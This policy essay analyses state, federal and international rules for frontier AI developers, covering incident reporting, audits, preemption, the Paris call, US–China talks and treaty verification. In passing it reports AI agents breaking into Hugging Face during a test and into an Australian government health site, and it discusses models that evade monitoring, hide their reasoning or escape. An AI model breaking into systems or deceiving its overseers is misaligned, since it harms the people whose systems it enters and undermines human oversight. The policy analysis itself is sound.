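None of the three laws lets an official block a model because it is dangerous. New York and Illinois do forbid large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement naming the developer's owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day.

The larger fines are also small relative to a large developer's revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, while the European Union's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue must still report incidents and publish basic facts about their frontier models, but the clauses that set the main fines mention only large developers.

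The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers theft of model weights or loss of control, if either causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Only the clause on deception could have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody, and OpenAI might have argued that even that clause didn't apply. A shorter reporting deadline would not help with incidents that fall outside the definition.

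OpenAI and Anthropic have since asked California to widen the definition to include models that bypass safeguards or exceed the authority people gave them, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*. They were responding to Governor Newsom's September executive order, N-9-26, which by itself created no new duties for companies.

The whistleblower clauses have a similar gap. In California and Illinois, they cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who trains models might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53. The AI whistleblower clauses also protect only reports to officials or to people inside the company, not to a newspaper.

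### What changed after SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced both SB 53 and SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, but SB 53 requires much less. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Wiener based SB 53 on a report by an expert group Newsom had convened, which strongly emphasized transparency. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* notes that SB 53 omits the "kill switch" and outside audits that earlier proposals would have required.

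The companies gained most when SB 53 dropped SB 1047's central rule, which would have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 instead requires them to describe how they judge such risks and to follow what they describe. They also have 15 days to report an incident, instead of the 72 hours in SB 1047. For a first violation that caused harm, SB 1047 would have let a court fine a company up to 10% of a model's computing cost, or $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million, although victims can still sue for damages.

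In return, the companies accepted legal duties to do things that several of them already did voluntarily. The legislature found that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently. The quarterly summaries on internal use were probably more demanding, because a company might otherwise tell nobody about the risks of a model it hasn't released.

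Anthropic probably supported SB 53 because the bill required less of developers, leaving them to choose their own safety practices, as the company had asked in 2024. But Anthropic was the only frontier developer that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee named among the supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. The committee warned that some of these groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

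New York also weakened its bill. The original RAISE bill would have barred developers from releasing models they judged to carry an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The final version dropped this rule. The state also cut the fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and copied California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

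Illinois then proposed stricter requirements and met less resistance. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reported that the state's House voted unanimously for compulsory audits, and OpenAI supported the state's transparency legislation. The modest demands of SB 53 help explain how the first law passed in 2025, but not why resistance was weaker in 2026. By then the companies had been subject to SB 53 for several months, and OpenAI wanted states to pass similar laws so that it would not face a different one in each.

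### Who checks the companies

Illinois's auditor will examine whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework, and how good its internal controls are. The auditor will not have to decide whether the developer's models are safe. This is close to the compliance audit that OpenAI and Google favour and narrower than the review Anthropic wants.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest". If the term covers only shares, a consulting firm that sells other services to the developer could still qualify as its auditor.

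The developer must show auditors the unredacted versions of whatever it publishes. It can make them read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking, which protects trade secrets but will slow the work. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the law may not see everything the auditor found.

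California has started by regulating auditors, through two bills that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 (CIO Dive). AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide what qualifies an organisation to assess the risks of AI systems and when it should lose that status. Grounds for removal will include conflicts of interest and misleading audit reports.

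Using these organisations is voluntary. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the act does not make an audit a condition of developing or deploying AI. The act also sets no size threshold and no fines for developers. The two laws could still become important if California later makes audits compulsory, because the state would already have a list of approved auditors. Illinois made audits compulsory first, so its developers may have to find qualified auditors in 2028 before anyone has agreed on what qualifications auditors need.

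### One standard or a patchwork?

Lawyers who advise AI companies disagree about whether the three laws together set a common standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) largely agrees. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), instead describes an "emerging patchwork".

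For now the first description is more accurate. A company could meet nearly all the requirements of the three laws by writing one framework for all three states, reporting every incident within 72 hours, registering in New York and Illinois, and hiring one auditor. The cost would be small for a firm with $500 million in revenue.

State laws could still diverge later, though. One bill in the New York State Senate deals with outside verification of whether developers follow their frameworks, and another would require minimum standards for the frameworks themselves by July 2028. If California adopts its expert panel's proposal for emergency shutdown orders, its law will differ from the others in a way that developers can't resolve by preparing one set of documents for every state. A company can meet the strictest reporting deadline everywhere, but it can't easily keep running a model in Illinois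 that California has ordered it to shut down completely.

### Should Congress override the states?

Congress can make a federal law a minimum, which states may exceed, or a maximum, which they may not. Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within seven days. The table shows the deadline a developer would face in each state.

| | Today | Federal minimum | Federal maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
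| California | 15 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| New York and Illinois | 3 days | 3 days | 7 days |

A federal minimum would tighten California's deadline and leave the other two unchanged. A federal maximum would give every state the same deadline but weaken two of the three laws. Congress could also forbid state rules without writing any of its own, as Republicans in Congress tried to do in 2025.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried and failed to put a similar measure into the annual defence bill. President Trump then issued an executive order to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order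 can't repeal a state law by itself, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act anyway.

#### The case for one national rule

A frontier model is the same product in every state, so the state with the strictest rules may end up deciding how a company behaves everywhere. California's legislature could in effect set rules for people in Texas, who did not elect it. Many of the largest developers also have their headquarters in California (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*), which gives that state unusual power over a national industry.

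The federal government also has classified information that states lack, and testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon may require it. A state agency would struggle to do such testing well. If a state halted a model that the armed forces were using, someone would need the authority to settle the dispute. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by not applying where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

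Lawmakers in California and Illinois accept the argument for uniform rules within their own borders. California's SB 53 overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois's SB 315 gives the state sole authority to regulate frontier models.

#### The case for state freedom

States have passed laws regulating AI, but Congress has not passed similar legislation. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's SB 813, called Washington "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks (McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for action from every level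 of government (MLex, *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*, 2026).

States can also try different rules and copy what works. Nobody yet knows whether compulsory audits will find much, and Illinois won't start to produce evidence until 2028. A federal law passed before then that barred stricter state rules would probably leave audits out or lock in one untested version of them. Congress took years to consider its first frontier AI law and might take as long to correct any mistakes in it.

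On frontier safety, thezvi shares Amodei's preference for a federal minimum, but he would let Congress override the states on more ordinary matters, such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety. OpenAI favors almost the opposite division. Pielemeier and colleagues found that it wants the federal government to handle national security and highly technical reviews, and states to lead on child safety, energy and education. Under that division, a state could lose its say over frontier risks, where thezvi wants it to keep one.

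Illinois's SB 315 offers a better compromise. It lets a developer follow a federal law instead, provided the federal law is substantially equivalent and requires audits at least as strict. Companies would then have one set of rules, and Congress could not replace a stronger law with a weak one. Anthropic's condition for accepting preemption is similar. But a state agency decides whether the federal law is equivalent, and a company that wants certainty would prefer Congress to decide.

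#### The bills in Congress

In December 2026, no federal proposal was close to settling whether the same rules would bind all developers. Sanders and Casar's bill would pause advanced development until federal rules exist, and the Banks–Schiff bill deals only with antitrust. The October draft that Anthropic promoted would displace some state laws, so it fits poorly with Amodei's preference for a federal minimum. The three export bills he endorsed in November, which thezvi lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, would not set model-testing rules for American developers.

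### Should compliance protect a company from lawsuits?

A person harmed by an AI system can usually sue for negligence, which means proving that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A company that has followed every safety law may think it unfair that a jury might still make it pay damages.

The first version of SB 813 would have given such companies some protection. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that if an approved private body had certified a model, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. The final law drops this presumption. A court may consider an audit done to the state's standards as evidence "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

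The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) went much further when Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. Suppose a company published a good protocol but carelessly skipped one of its tests, and the model caused a disaster that the test would have prevented. If a court found the company careless but not reckless, it would not have to compensate the victims.

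There is a reasonable argument for giving audited companies some protection from lawsuits. An audit report that lists a company's failings is useful to anyone who later sues the company, so companies may choose lenient auditors or avoid voluntary audits. Protection would give them a reason to choose rigorous auditors. It would also help smaller firms, which can't afford a long lawsuit even if they win.

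Under the present state laws, a company writes the framework it has to follow. If obeying that framework protected it from lawsuits, the company would in effect decide how careful the law requires it to be. Protection would make more sense if a public body set demanding standards and checked that companies met them, though even those standards might not anticipate a new danger. Amodei and thezvi both oppose any such protection. The final version of SB 813 seems about right, because a careful company can show the court its audit and an injured person can still argue that the audit missed something.

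California, New York and Illinois all leave existing legal remedies in place. New York and Illinois also rule out private lawsuits under their acts, so a victim can't demand damages just because a developer broke its framework. The attorney general can seek a fine for that, but the victim has to rely on existing law.

### Money and the 2026 elections

People and companies in this dispute have also funded election campaigns. The best-known committee on the industry's side, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one national framework and opposes separate state laws. Meta set up its own committees that year to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports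 candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Those sums are early commitments and a single donation, not each side's total spending by November. The opponents of state regulation seem to have begun with several times as much money. The sums are also much larger than what Anthropic and OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

Meta's and Andreessen Horowitz's spending matches what they say in public. Anthropic's mostly does too, although its October draft bill would have overridden some of the state laws that the candidates it helps usually defend.

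OpenAI's case is harder. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a committee funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose as its first target Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act. By the following summer OpenAI was recommending the act to other states as a model. The company can fairly answer that Brockman's donations are his own and that New York had weakened the law in the meantime. Brockman has also dropped a planned further donation. Still, a legislator considering whether to sponsor a similar bill would notice that the committee had campaigned against Bores.

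Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. Voters had many reasons for their choice, so it is unclear whether either side's AI spending changed the result. Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote starting in January, which makes a federal law that only bans state regulation less likely. But Trump can veto a strict federal minimum, so for now the state laws are likely to remain the only binding American rules written for frontier developers.

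## Can agreement reach beyond American companies?

American state laws have little power over a laboratory in Hangzhou that trains a model there and lets anyone download it. A limit on all frontier AI has to include foreign developers and governments, and China, the most important of them, has so far agreed to very little.

### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 heads of government, AI executives and researchers, many by video. Six governments signed the resulting declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Google, Meta and China did not sign. Neither did the United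 States, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

The declaration is open to new signatures, so the list may have changed since. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes the British prime minister as joining the call but does not mention a signature.

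The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down any model operations they control, "including during training and internal use". That would cover agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face during a test, but the text doesn't specify when a company must use these mechanisms or who could order it to.

The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already admits evaluators on narrow terms need not change anything. On early warning, the signatories commit to sharing information about serious incidents but set no deadline, and agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Under the Seoul commitments, each company at least agreed to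 name a level of risk at which it would stop. The Paris call has no such clause, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak.

The official copies of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ on an important word, "verification". The Élysée and Dutch copies include it among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian copy leaves it out.

#### Why Mistral and Cohere signed

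Under the Paris declaration, developers must meet standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so Canada could decide what Cohere has to do, rather than a body founded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Cohere's Aidan Gomez, who had accused the American laboratories of forming a cartel, had asked for something like this in September. He said that the solutions would come from the public and government, in consultation with industry, and that countries had to coordinate globally (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He also thought Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules should raise red flags, and the declaration makes no such request.

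The declaration also requires little of developers who release open weights. Its shutdown duty covers only operations within a developer's control, so Mistral doesn't have to shut down copies on other people's computers. The signatories acknowledge the danger of abliteration but want to preserve the benefits of open models. Mistral had already accepted more demanding duties when it signed the EU's Code of Practice. The two signatures support Gomez's claim that he objects more to who writes the rules than to having rules, though signing a declaration that requires so little is weak evidence for it.

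#### The absent parties

Google's absence is only weak evidence that it rejects the duties, since it signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code. At least one of Meta's leaders also appears worried about the danger. On 22 November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

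The two governments are harder to do without. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, questioned how effective the promises could be without the two countries that lead the race. China has signed international AI statements before. It was among 58 countries that endorsed the statement of an earlier Paris summit in February 2025, according to a list from the Canadian Prime Minister's Office (2025). The list includes neither the United States nor Britain. That statement was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and it contained few demands on developers.

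### What Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a trade body with close links to the state. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about their safety measures and study frontier risks. In July 2025, the alliance issued an expanded version that added a commitment to international cooperation.

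These promises resemble the ones American companies made to President Biden in 2023 and have the same weakness, since each company judges itself. They also lack the Seoul commitment to stop at a stated level of risk, which Zhipu had accepted separately. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a safety framework that is closer to Western ones, with "red lines" a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give earlier warning.

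Chinese law already lets the government keep an AI model off the market, a power that American developers are still arguing about. Most companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must first complete a security assessment and register with regulators. The assessments largely cover political and other forbidden content, so passing one is little evidence that a model couldn't help someone make a weapon. But if officials wanted to add a test for that, they would already have the authority to enforce it.

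#### Open weights and a common limit

Many of the leading Chinese developers publish their weights, as the makers of Kimi K3 did in July, and this makes a shared limit fragile. Suppose American and Chinese companies agreed not to offer any model above a certain level of ability, and one Chinese developer then published a model that exceeded it. Everyone would have the model permanently, and the companies that had kept the agreement would probably abandon it because their customers could get free what they were holding back. If a closed-model company broke the same rule, it could withdraw its model and the agreement might recover.

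Open release makes outside testing easier, because anyone can download a published model and test it without the developer's permission. If the developer publishes the base model, outsiders can also measure its log-perplexity on a secret text. But they can't test models the developer hasn't released.

### The US–China dialogue

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official wordings side by side. They are almost identical, apart from Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and neither defines an incident.

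Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. They want the two governments to start talking regularly before they need to. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. An American message calling it an accident would have helped only if those officials believed it, and they are more likely to believe people they already deal with.

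In November Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said they were still establishing the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks, and nobody has published its terms. In 2024 Biden and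 Xi did publish their shared view that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though that covers far fewer decisions than the Shenzhen agreement.

The talks also took place amid new restrictions. Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* reports that on 15 November the US State Department released a ten-country declaration on protecting AI supply chains, written with China in mind. A day later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* mentions another source of friction, Jensen Huang's abrupt resignation as Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip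 curbs would test the détente.

Amodei wants both tighter chip controls and, eventually, an agreement with authoritarian governments. The controls could make an agreement more likely, because Beijing would gain something if Washington lifted them. But they could also convince Beijing that American talk of safety is a way to keep China behind.

Trump has more or less ruled out a limit on the pace of AI development. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency next year, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would be based on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit.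 The United States and China, which were both absent from the Paris list, belong to the G20 but could still refuse to sign.

### Where scientists from rival countries agree

Scientists have been more specific than their governments. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell meet Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek power without authorisation, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself or deceive its developers about its abilities. Later meetings, in Venice and Shanghai, called for research on verification and for red lines that could be checked internationally.

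The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including Chinese academics and staff of leading American companies. The participants divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. They also looked for work that rivals could safely share, since even competitors benefit when everyone can measure a danger more accurately.

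Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which the governments at Britain's Bletchley Park summit commissioned in 2023. The first full edition, in January 2025, had 96 authors and an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, including the United States and China. It summarises the evidence and recommends no policies, which helps explain how so many governments could take part.

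#### Why pace is harder

Chinese and American researchers can both use a better test for dangerous biological knowledge in AI models, because it doesn't change which company is ahead. A limit on the pace of AI development directly affects which company is ahead, and it costs money from the first day. By contrast, a promise never to build a system that deceives its makers costs nothing until somebody is close to building one and would profit from it.

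Agreement on red lines can also hide disagreement. The rule that AI should not improve itself without human approval sounds close to a limit on recursive self-improvement. But a company whose AI did nearly all the research could comply by having a manager approve each new model. Amodei's waiting period, by contrast, would restrict that company. Two governments could therefore endorse the same red line while one of them pursued recursive self-improvement as fast as it could.

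The scientists also speak only for themselves. Neither Yao nor Bengio can commit DeepSeek or OpenAI to anything. Their work is most useful for preparing the tests and definitions that negotiators would otherwise have to invent in a hurry.

### Does Chinese competition make restraint futile?

The argument from competition is that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them, and the world will get the same dangerous AI from a less trustworthy source. The strength of this argument depends first on how far behind Chinese companies are. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Such estimates rest mainly on models that outsiders can test, and companies in both countries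 may have better ones in private.

Some arithmetic shows what a lead can buy. Suppose the Americans are L months ahead, measured in progress at today's speed. They slow to a fraction r of that speed, while the Chinese move at a fraction c. If c is greater than r, China catches up after L/(c − r) months. By then the Americans have gained (1 − r) × L/(c − r) months of extra time for safety work. With a six-month lead:

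| American speed | Chinese speed | China catches up after | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 6 months | 6 months |
| Half | Full | 12 months | 6 months |
| Half | Three quarters | 24 months | 12 months |
| Half | Half | Never | No fixed limit |

If China keeps going at full speed, American developers with a six-month lead can delay their work by a total of six months before China catches up, whether they pause or slow down gradually. Amodei says coordinated pacing need not give up the American lead, but this is true only if Chinese developers slow down by as much as the Americans do.

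Chinese companies might slow down somewhat even without a treaty. They learn from American models, partly through distillation, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. Chip controls could slow them too. The third row of the table shows how much even a modest slowdown in China would help.

There is also a good case against giving up any of the American lead. If AI is about to accelerate its own development, six months could be the difference between a small advantage and a permanent one. Chinese agents could steal an American model's weights and close the gap immediately. A government that has given up its lead also has less to offer in a negotiation.

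A unilateral American slowdown could still reduce the risk of catastrophe, because an American accident is dangerous whatever China does. Suppose American and Chinese developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If the Americans halve their risk by being careful and the Chinese change nothing, the chance of at least one falls to 14.5%. The gain would disappear if the delay put a much more reckless developer in the lead. Competition with China is therefore a reason to keep a unilateral slowdown short, and a stronger reason to seek a mutual one.

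### What a treaty would have to verify

Neither government would accept a mutual slowdown on the other's word. What inspectors needed to see would depend on the kind of limit.

| Limit | What inspectors would need to see | An obvious way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power for training | Where the advanced chips are and what they are running | Hide some chips |
| Lowest permitted log-perplexity | The best base model's score on a secret text | Show them a weaker model |
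| Waiting period before a new model helps with research | How staff and agents use the model every day | Call the work safety research |
| Ban on publishing dangerous weights | The model before its release | Leak it anonymously |

Computing power is the easiest to count, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips that few factories can make. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might monitor these runs. Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records of each run. Inspectors would then check that the snapshots from a random sample of chips matched the records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

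The sample can be small. If a country has a million known chips and uses 1% of them for a forbidden run, 300 chips chosen at random would all miss it with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But if the country had put 10,000 chips in a building the inspectors didn't know about, sampling the known chips wouldn't reveal them. The first count of the country's chips would be the most difficult because of years of smuggling and unrecorded sales.

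A waiting period would be far harder to police, because it concerns how a company uses a model it is allowed to have. Inspectors would need roughly the access METR has at Anthropic, and Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from METR. It is difficult to imagine Anthropic giving more access to inspectors who answered partly to the Chinese government, or DeepSeek giving American inspectors similar access.

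How quickly inspectors detected violations would matter as much as what they could access. They could miss small violations as long as they caught a large one before it gave the violator a decisive lead. If rivals were about six months apart, an annual inspection would often come too late.

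## What made common safety rules work in other industries?

A treaty on AI would need inspectors whom neither Washington nor Beijing yet accepts. But American nuclear power companies have let engineers from rival firms inspect their plants for decades. Experience in nuclear power and three other fields suggests what a common approach to AI would need in order to last. An idea from legal theory helps explain how people who disagree about the danger could accept the same rule in the first place.

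### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reason

Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, described how people who disagree on fundamental principles settle legal disputes by agreeing on the result and a fairly narrow reason for it. When they can't agree on an abstraction, they turn to something more specific. For example, two councillors who disagree about the purpose of government can still vote for the same speed limit outside a school.

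People can also agree on an abstract phrase while disagreeing about what it covers. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives freedom of speech as an example and says that constitutions depend on such phrases. AI companies already have several such agreements, such as their common support for "independent audits".

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to the dispute between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study its long-term dangers. They think such an agreement makes sense when a disagreement looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent. AI seems to meet the first condition, since weeks of organised debate between worried experts and sceptics barely changed anyone's forecast. Stix and Maas suggest that the two groups could cooperate on, for example, rules for military AI or rules against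 disinformation.

Stix and Maas also offer a precedent from arms control. They credit scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s with preparing the way for the 1972 treaty that limited those systems. The scientists kept to a few concrete policy goals and built links with their Soviet counterparts.

### An example: reporting incidents

Suppose a law requires AI companies to report certain incidents to the government within 72 hours. One supporter worries about present harms and wants companies to be accountable to the people they harm. Another fears losing control of AI and wants early warning of systems that evade their developers. A third works in national security and wants to know what is getting into government computers.

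In Australia, an OpenAI agent infiltrated a government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety and Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government called the disclosure of the incident inadequate. In November it accepted a review that recommended considering compulsory reporting with a time limit, and announced plans for a law covering every frontier company that operates in Australia.

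Other incidents would divide the three supporters:

| Incident | Present harms | Loss of control | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a government health website | Report | Report | Report |
| An AI system sends police a false murder tip | Report | Report if nobody told it to | Little interest |
| A hiring tool rejects applicants because of their race | Report | Little interest | Little interest |
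| A model hides its reasoning during an internal test | Little interest | Report | Perhaps |
| Spies steal a model's weights | Little interest | Report | Report |

They could still agree to include all five, because a report that doesn't interest one of them would hardly burden that person. Secrecy would be harder to settle, because the first supporter wants the public to read the reports, while the third wants to hide unrepaired weaknesses from attackers. Without changing their minds about human extinction, they might accept a confidential report within 72 hours and a public summary once the company has fixed the problem.

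Stix and Maas warn that a sloppy agreement may settle on a principle too vague to require anything. For example, "Companies should report serious incidents" would satisfy all three supporters but leave each company to decide what is serious. Australia's announcement left the difficult details (definitions, thresholds and penalties) for later.

Stix and Maas also call such agreements brittle, because nobody has worked out their limits. If the reports showed agents escaping every month, the second supporter might demand a halt to development, and the other two might refuse. A quick agreement can also end a discussion that would have led everyone to a better policy.

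Companies may break even a precise rule, and other industries have handled that problem with very different results.

### Nuclear power

After the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the utilities that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because they believed one more accident could ruin them all. The blogger Jack Devanney adds that they also had a financial reason, since a federal liability law, the Price-Anderson Act, effectively made the plants one another's insurers.

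INPO sends inspection teams to every plant. Many of the inspectors are engineers on loan from other utilities, which supplied more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. The teams compare each plant with standards that often exceed the legal minimum, then give it a written report and a numerical rating, as INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) explains. Between visits, INPO monitors each plant's data, and managers can compare their reactors with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

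INPO's reports are confidential, but utilities that belong to the industry's collective insurer have told INPO to share them with the insurer. If a utility ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which would make its plants hard to insure. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to do so.

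The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses and inspects the same plants that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) assesses. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

The industry's record improved greatly. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had none of these shutdowns. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates had each fallen to a seventh of their earlier level.

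These are INPO's own figures, and they don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. But *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns.

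Safety also saved nuclear plants money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. An AI company that delays a model for safety may save nothing comparable, so it has less reason to welcome an inspector who recommends a delay.

INPO's good reputation can weaken the case for government oversight. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive" than his own agency's, and he has defended plans for fewer NRC inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If the NRC cuts back too far, INPO will lose some of the regulatory pressure that helps make it effective.

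### The chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish between companies. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

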